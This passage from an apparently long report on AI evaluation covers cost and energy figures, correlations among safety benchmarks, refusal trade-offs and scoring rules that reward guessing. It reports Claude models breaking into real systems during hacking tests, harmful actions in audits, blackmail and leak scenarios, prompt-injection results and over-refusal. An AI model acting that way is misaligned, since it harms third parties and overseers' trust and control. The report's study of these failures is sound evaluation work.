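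Other differences come from outdated prices. HAL recorded 16 runs of OpenAI's o3 at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but the price later fell to $2 and $8. The older figures may have been right at the time, but they make o3 look five times as expensive as it would be for a new buyer. Leaderboards can avoid this problem by publishing token counts, so that anyone can apply current prices.

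The recalculated costs are estimates, because some logs were incomplete and the researchers had to assume how much of the input came from the cache.

### Energy, water and carbon

AI companies rarely publish how much energy their systems use. The most detailed measurement is in Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recorded the power drawn by the machines that run the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), slightly less than a television uses in nine seconds.

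The AI chips accounted for 58% of this energy, and the processors and memory of their host computers for 25%. Machines that were idle but ready for sudden demand used 10%, and cooling and other overhead used 8%. The figure leaves out training, external networks and users' own devices. When the researchers counted only active AI chips in the most efficient data centers, the figure fell to 0.10 Wh. Measurements of the same service can therefore differ by a factor of 2.4 depending on what they include.

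Bahi adjusted published estimates so that they all include servers and data center overhead but not idle machines. The table compares the results for two heavier tasks with the companies' own figures.

| Task | Energy | Method | What the figure includes |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Measured | AI chips, host computers, idle machines, overhead |
| Median Gemini text prompt, narrow count | 0.10 Wh | Measured | Active AI chips only |
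| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Stated by OpenAI's chief executive | Not disclosed |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | Mostly modelled | Servers, overhead |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | Estimated from tokens | Servers, overhead |

Five independent estimates for ordinary chat are fairly consistent, ranging from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. The figures for reasoning (1.1 to 34 Wh) and agents (60 to 290 Wh) are much less certain. The agent figure is a single analyst's estimate and depends heavily on how much energy a cache read uses, which no provider discloses.

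Researchers can measure energy use on their own hardware. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) measured the energy a coding agent's graphics chip used per token: 30.5 millijoules for uncached input, 1.36 for a cache read and 967 for output. At these rates, the $0.36 run above would use about 3.2 Wh. Output would account for 85% of the energy but only 42% of the price, so a run's price isn't a reliable guide to its energy use.

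Readings from the graphics chips alone also miss much of the energy used. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a computer running a coding agent on 50 bug-fixing tasks drew 1,406 watts on average, and its two graphics chips used only 56% of that. How efficiently a company runs a model matters even more. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter model at 0.12 Wh per request in a basic setup and 0.0011 Wh, about 100 times less, in an optimised one. An energy figure therefore describes a model on particular hardware, with particular software and demand.

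Energy figures also go out of date quickly. Google says the energy used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

The water and carbon figures depend on further choices about what to count. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers cooling at the data center. Mukherjee (2026) explains in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* that it omits the water that power plants use, and researchers put the full figure far higher. Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt includes a credit for the clean energy the company buys. Its 2024 emissions were 94 grams per kilowatt-hour with this credit and 345 without it. Using the second number raises the estimate to about 0.09 grams per prompt.

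### From a typical prompt to a total

Google reports the median because a few very demanding prompts can pull up the mean. The median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts can badly underestimate the total. Suppose 900 prompts use 0.3 Wh each and 100 use 4 Wh each. The median is 0.3 Wh, and multiplying it by 1,000 prompts gives 300 Wh. The real total is 670 Wh, and the 100 heavy prompts account for about 60% of it.

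In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) found a similar pattern when they modelled AI use at Australian universities. The most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. A single message can also set off several model calls that the user never sees. Because of both effects, multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts underestimated total use by a factor of about 3.4. In a 2030 scenario with much more use of agents, the factor was about 15.

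These results come from a simulation with uncertain inputs. Its estimate for a university with 20,000 students is 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a range from 3.1 to 47.1. An organisation that wants to know its total energy use still needs the mean energy use per call across all its model calls, including the hidden ones.

### The cost of running evaluations

Evaluations themselves can be expensive, particularly for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on a selection of HAL's benchmarks at about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running the most expensive model it considered once through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software tasks, cost over $2,200. Running each task five times to measure consistency would cost over $11,000.

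*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses a simulated caller and a model judge, which add to the expense of running the agent. It needs 1,875 conversations per model, each lasting four to five minutes, for a total of 125 to 156 hours. Evaluators can shorten the wait by running tasks in parallel, as HAL did on hundreds of virtual machines, but a faster model shortens only part of the evaluation. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) found that agents' interactions with the test environment took about 34% of the evaluation time on one benchmark and 41% on another.

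*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of any given level of performance had dropped dramatically, but the cost of running benchmarks had stayed level or risen. According to the study, this makes testing hard to afford for academic and independent groups and favours private firms with more capital.

Running only medium-difficulty tasks, which separate agents best, saves money but can distort the cost estimate. Srinivasan and Menzies found that attempts at the hardest SWE-bench tasks cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for medium ones. Testing only on medium tasks underestimated the cost of the whole benchmark by about 20%. A separate random sample of tasks largely corrected this error on SWE-bench. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) adds that a partial test can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. *EarlyEval* instead tries to predict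 from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed.

Evaluators who only need to choose an agent can also stop testing the weak ones. In successive halving, they spend the same amount on each candidate, drop the less accurate half, and repeat with the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with the recorded SWE-bench results. Running all 34 candidates on all 48 tasks cost $5,399.89. Successive halving reached the researchers' target for $353.62, or 6.5% of the full cost, compared with $755.98 for testing every candidate on randomly chosen tasks.

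The target was fairly lenient. It required the method to choose, 80% of the time, an affordable agent that was indistinguishable from the best affordable one on the full data. On benchmarks where agents can barely be distinguished, almost any choice would pass. Even with a quarter of the full budget, successive halving found the most accurate affordable SWE-bench agent only 60.5% of the time, although its choices were on average 1.4 points less accurate than that agent. The simulation also assumed that evaluators knew what each task would cost before running it. Successive halving was the cheapest method or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks with that knowledge, but the cheapest on only four without it.

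## Do the indicators measure different things?

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that scored only their hacking skill. Anthropic describes four such incidents, involving seven runs, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. The models were told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

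The score for such an exercise depends on whether the model finds the secret, so it measures performance. The transcripts also contained evidence about safety and behaviour, which the score couldn't reflect. Two models that fail to find the secret get the same score, even if one stayed within the exercise and the other entered a stranger's database.

This evidence was also hard to interpret. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away signs that the systems were real and had kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

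Anthropic's behavioural audits hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. When the company later simulated one, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. These rates probably overestimate how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because the automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour.

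A skill score can therefore miss a safety problem completely. But many published scores with different names overlap heavily, either because their formulas are similar or because they all mainly reflect how capable a model is. Researchers usually check for overlap with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two tests put the same models. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

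where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give +1 and opposite orders give −1.

### Overlap by definition

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced the HELM benchmark suite. The researchers tested 30 models on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, using seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Earlier benchmarks had mostly measured accuracy and left properties such as toxicity to separate tests. HELM covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric, so researchers could see how the metrics were related on the same scenarios.

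To measure robustness, the researchers made small changes to each item, such as adding typos, and counted the model's worst result across all versions. They measured fairness the same way, with changes such as a different dialect or different gendered words. Both metrics are therefore accuracy scores with a penalty for sensitivity to the changes.

Suppose model A answers 90% of items correctly but gets a tenth of those wrong when typos are added, while model B answers 60% correctly and still gets all of those right. If wrong answers stay wrong, worst-case accuracy is 81% for A and 60% for B, so A looks more robust even though typos affect only A. The ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use reverses the order, with 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

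In HELM's results, accuracy, robustness and fairness were very strongly correlated. Liang and colleagues attributed this partly to how they chose to measure robustness and fairness, although the result for fairness surprised them. The metrics weren't completely redundant. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the third-ranked model's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the researchers altered the wording.

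The researchers also measured group differences through gender bias, defined as how unevenly a model's own text mentioned men and women. Models that did better on worst-case fairness tended to do worse on gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5. Someone looking for the "least biased" model could therefore choose a different model depending on the metric.

The relationship between two metrics can also change from one test to the next. OpenBookQA and HellaSwag both test common sense, but more accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA and worse calibrated on HellaSwag.

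### Correlation with general capability

Tests with quite different formulas can still overlap if more capable models do better on all of them. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models:

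capability score = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>12</sub>z<sub>12</sub>

Here z is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. The capability score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. Finally, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

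| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Finds the answer given in the text | +76.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists known jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Doesn't guess when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
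| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so ETHICS was at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability test.

ETHICS and the sycophancy test both concern ethical behaviour, but ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of what is right, which increases with capability. The sycophancy test measures a model's propensity to agree with users' opinions, which was stronger in the more capable chat models of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference between knowledge and propensity may apply more widely, but they advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of assuming it.

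Indicators with a strong negative correlation also overlap. Once we know how capable a model is, we learn little more about how it ranks from its WMDP score. The test may still be useful for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model, since that model's score should no longer fit the usual correlation with capability.

### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

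The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of test. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and another calibration metric, root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and a is its actual accuracy on answers with that confidence. The first term is the squared calibration error. The second term, called refinement, is small when a is close to 0 or 1, so it is small for a model that gets nearly everything right.

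Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%, while model B is right 95% of the time and its stated confidence is always 80%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Refinement term | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |

B gets a much better Brier score because it is more accurate, even though its confidence is 15 points too low and A's is exactly right. The Brier score works well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy barely changes, but between models it mostly reflects accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues included it in their overall reliability score, so some of the modest reliability gain they found may be a gain in accuracy.

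### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce that the model is safer. The developer might do this in good faith, because a benchmark's name can suggest that it measures something separate from capability. Psychologists call this mistake the jangle fallacy, which means assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

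The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. As an example, they cited Google DeepMind, which reported results on the disambiguated BBQ questions as a safety metric, although the benchmark's creators had included those questions mainly as a contrast to the ambiguous ones.

A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something important. A hospital choosing a chatbot should care whether it repeats medical myths, and it matters little to patients whether the better chatbot avoids them because of safety training or because it knows more medicine. Ren and colleagues accept that such a benchmark may capture a real safety property. But they argue that the property will probably improve anyway as models get more capable, so safety researchers should work on problems that won't improve with capability.

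This is a good argument about where to direct research, but it is much less helpful for choosing a model. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as the researchers acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

### Do tests of the same property agree?

Desai and colleagues asked whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly, and whether benchmarks with different labels rank them differently. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as bias. They dropped four benchmarks where the best models barely beat the median model, and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

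Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Many correlations between tests of the same kind (bias, refusal or the ability to detect unsafe content) were close to zero or negative. Among capability benchmarks, reasoning tests correlated about as well with knowledge tests as with each other, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities.

The researchers also analysed individual answers using item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. When the pair was a reasoning test and a knowledge test, separate scores improved the predictions by an average of 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This was no larger than the improvement for two reasoning tests (0.016). The improvement was 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, so those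 benchmarks behaved less like measures of one property.

How well two benchmarks agreed depended more on their format than on their label. Desai and colleagues compared three formats: multiple-choice tests, free-text tests scored by exact matching and free-text tests scored by a model judge. In a regression predicting agreement, having the same format had a coefficient of 0.275, about twice that of having the same label (0.138). A benchmark's race and gender versions also agreed more with each other than with other benchmarks' tests of bias against the same group.

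*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the effect of format more directly by giving five models the same items with and without answer options. Without the options, measured safety was 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 19.6 points higher on a sycophancy test. The two versions needed different scorers, so these gaps reflect both format and scoring. They still show that a model's score can change by almost 20 points on the same questions.

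Desai and colleagues also looked at individual benchmarks that might be mislabelled. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests (the difference in average correlation was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. This fits Ren and colleagues' result for the disambiguated questions, on which a model can do well by reading carefully. This matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish for a new model.

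Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, were more closely related to scores on knowledge tests than to scores on other bias tests, but the relationship was negative, so models that did better on knowledge tests tended to do worse on it. A model has to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and it loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned more about real income inequality could therefore score lower.

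These results probably aren't limited to older models. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and found similar patterns.

### Four agent-safety benchmarks

A developer could easily make the mistake of comparing models on one agent-safety benchmark and treating the result as a general safety ranking. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this mistake in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, testing up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model judges whether transcripts of other agents' work are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

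R-Judge's main metric turned out to reward a useless strategy. F1 combines precision P, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall R, the share of unsafe transcripts that the model catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the transcripts are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe transcripts to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 97% of the safe transcripts as safe, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702.

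Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of unsafe transcripts caught and the share of safe ones cleared. The "always unsafe" strategy then scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, no better than guessing. The choice of metric also affects how closely R-Judge appears to track capability. MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of safe transcripts cleared.

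AgentDojo had results for only five models, but 18 models completed the other three benchmarks. The table shows four of those 18 models, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer.

| Model | R-Judge, safe transcripts cleared | InjecAgent, injections resisted | AgentHarm, harmful tasks avoided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
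| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but it was the worst at recognising safe transcripts as safe and nearly the worst at resisting injections. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to incompetence, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

Early in the study, the researchers seemed to have found a trade-off. Among the first seven models, those that cleared more safe transcripts did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The rank correlation between two unrelated tests varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18, so a result of −0.64 from seven models is not very surprising. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation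 of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Correlations with capability can also be unstable. In fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail people or leak information, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse. The correlation was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 in an expanded set of 40, although the change could be due to chance. A correlation between two tests describes the particular models tested and may not hold for the next generation.

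### Does low agreement mean bad tests?

Low agreement needn't mean that any of these tests is bad, because safety may have several parts that aren't strongly correlated. Desai and colleagues compare safety to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health, such as heart rate and muscle tone. A low correlation between two of the signs wouldn't be a reason to stop checking either one. Similarly, a model that refuses to help with fraud may still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

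*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found large differences among the 40 benchmarks it classified. In 13 of them, the danger comes from something in the agent's environment, such as a malicious email. The user asks for something harmful in only four. The others involve interactions between agents, incentives to break rules, or an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown. We shouldn't expect all of these to produce the same ranking.

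Tests of similar behaviour sometimes agree. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a test of whether models answer harmful requests under jailbreaks. Across 19 models, the correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that both tests measure harmful compliance. R-Judge and InjecAgent, which test other things, had no clear relationship with the jailbreak results.

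Benchmarks disagree partly because they cover different parts of safety, but that can't explain all the disagreement. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that all base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies. They collected 13 open models' responses to each benchmark's prompts and graded every response with all five benchmarks' scorers. Because the scorers graded the same responses, any differences in their grades came from the scoring, not the models.

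The scorer from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, rated 97% of responses to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe, while the other scorers rated between about 12% and 45% of the same responses as unsafe. Switching scorers typically changed a model's unsafe rate more than switching prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. Scorers had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

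Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. Their model rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, though, privacy rankings correlated at 0.69 with rankings for other harms. A model's privacy result therefore depended more on which benchmark it came from than on anything specific to privacy.

This is partly because the scorers define harm differently. If a model explains in general terms how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, some scorers mark the answer as unsafe, while others do so only if it gives usable instructions. Either rule could be reasonable, but a user needs to know which one produced the score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that only 79 of 210 safety benchmarks explicitly based their definitions or measures on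 an established framework, regulation or social standard. Without a clear definition, it is hard to tell whether two tests measure different things or one of them measures its target badly.

The choice of benchmark matters most for models in the middle of the ranking. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that Gemma 2 was always among the three safest of the 13 models, and two models modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. But the rank of one model adapted for finance varied by nine places, depending on the prompts and the scorer. A single benchmark may be enough to rule out a very unsafe model, but another benchmark could easily reverse the order of two models in the middle.

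## When does improving one indicator worsen another?

Training a model to refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too. Comparing different models can't show whether such a conflict is unavoidable, because models differ in many ways at once. A conflict is unavoidable only for systems on the Pareto frontier, where no possible system could do better on one indicator without doing worse on another. Below the frontier, a developer can improve both. The cause of a conflict is usually the best clue to whether it can be avoided.

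### Moving the refusal threshold

Suppose a model in effect gives each request a danger score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, because a nurse and a poisoner may ask much the same question about an overdose. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests, so harmful compliance falls and over-refusal rises, and raising it does the opposite.

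Better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests can reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms. Suppose the scores for each kind of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones.

| Gap between averages | Threshold | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
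| 2 | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

The stricter threshold in the second row cuts harmful compliance by more than half but nearly doubles over-refusal. If better training widens the gap to 3 points, both rates can fall to 7%.

A nurse and a poisoner can send the same words, so a developer can't always tell harmless requests from harmful ones by their wording alone. But it can find out more about the user. For example, Anthropic relaxes some biology safeguards on Claude Mythos 5.1 for researchers it has vetted.

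### Three factors behind eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They used item response theory to give each model an ability score on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score for every item they kept. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

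A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in the ability scores, while three factors explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

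HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and models' ability scores on the two had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

The negative correlation suggests that models differ more in how strict their developers made them than in how well they distinguish the two kinds of request. If they differed mainly in their ability to distinguish requests, the better models would do well on both kinds of test and the correlation would be positive. A correlation of −0.77 still leaves about 40% of the variation in one score unexplained by the other, so some models achieve a better combination of scores than others.

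Strictness had almost no relationship with truthfulness (0.01), so a developer needn't expect a stricter model to be less truthful. The third factor is harder to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three. The factors also match the scoring methods suspiciously closely. AdvBench and Health-ORSC may group together partly because both rely on matching phrases. Scoring methods are less of a concern for the refusal trade-off, which appears among benchmarks that all use model judges.

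Desai and colleagues found the same inverse relationship. In their analysis of individual answers, using separate ability scores for refusal and over-refusal tests improved predictions by an average of 0.062. This was the largest average improvement for any pairing of labels, and about three times the improvement for two refusal tests (0.021). The inverse relationship may explain part of the difference, because a single ability score can't go up on one test and down on the other.

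An average over the eight safety benchmarks can hide the trade-off, because five test refusal of harmful requests and only one tests over-refusal. If a developer made a model stricter, so that it gained 4 points on each of the five and lost 15 on OR-Bench-Hard, its average would rise by 0.6 points. Choosing about ten questions one at a time to suit the model gave estimates of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard scores with 18% to 34% less error than using ten random questions. Developers could therefore check both sides separately throughout training with few questions.

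### Mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September system card has examples of both a looser threshold and better discrimination. The company tested its models on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but here Mythos 5.1 refers to the model without a system prompt, and Fable 5.1 refers to the model on Anthropic's consumer site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

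| Model | Harmful requests not handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5, no system prompt | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| Mythos 5.1, no system prompt | 5.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5, consumer site | 0.5% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, consumer site | 0.5% | 0.34% |

Without a system prompt, the newer model did worse than Mythos 5 on harmful requests. It had almost no room to improve on harmless ones, because Mythos 5 already refused hardly any of them. On the consumer site, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 and was no worse on harmful ones. The system prompt acts much like a stricter threshold, but it reduced unsafe responses by almost 5 percentage points while raising over-refusal by only a third of a point.

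The threshold only partly explains the 5.3%. In some cases Mythos 5.1 refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. For example, it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades these responses strictly, and says that many of those it flagged actively discouraged drug use. A grader who favours harm reduction might have passed them.

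The same card reports progress on the separate classifiers that block hacking requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's test and blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did. They still blocked more of these tasks than the classifiers on the less capable Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model that is better at hacking. This seems reasonable, since the right threshold depends on both the harm a missed request could do and the number of false alarms users will tolerate.

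### Adding safeguards to the same model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 allow an unusually clean comparison, because they too are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers that look for work on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When one of them triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually takes over. Anthropic reports these scores in its June system card:

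| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder bugs) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer's screen) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The safeguards made almost no difference on the first three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs triggered a classifier and continued with Opus 4.8. If the whole 3.7-point gap came from these runs, switching models lowered their success rate by about 18 points. But with 445 runs per model, the gap could have a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so some of it may be due to chance. The newer pair had a similar gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

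ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in attacking a web browser's JavaScript engine. Fable 5's classifiers triggered in 407 of 410 runs. On average, Mythos 5 captured 10.75 of the benchmark's 16 flags and Opus 4.8 captured 5.56. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. This loss is unavoidable because the classifiers are meant to block attacks, but the loss on ordinary command-line work is a side effect that more accurate classifiers could reduce.

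The safeguards also reduce performance more for some users than for others. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback to the older model, but adds that the cybersecurity and biology filters appear quite sensitive. Most users would therefore barely notice the safeguards, while a security researcher might often get the older model.

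A safeguard against one danger can increase another. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against an automated attacker that hid instructions in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. Classifiers meant to stop users from misusing Fable 5.1 had redirected 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifiers may have let only the milder attacks through to Fable 5.1. Still, the classifiers seem to have left users more exposed to other people's attacks.

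This conflict comes from the choice of fallback model, and the product could avoid it by switching to a more robust model or by stopping. The conflict also didn't appear on a benchmark of attacks from public competitions, where the success rate was about 0.06% when Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most accuracy tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer should therefore guess, because guessing can only raise its score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such tests encourage developers to build models that present guesses as facts. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

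OpenAI, where most of these researchers worked, illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer were penalised by one point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

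Kalai and colleagues propose that tests set a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores 0, where t is the confidence threshold. If an answer has probability c of being correct, its expected score is c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), so answering is better than declining only if this is positive. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With the 90% threshold, a model would lose an average of 1 point by giving an answer that has an 80% chance of being correct.

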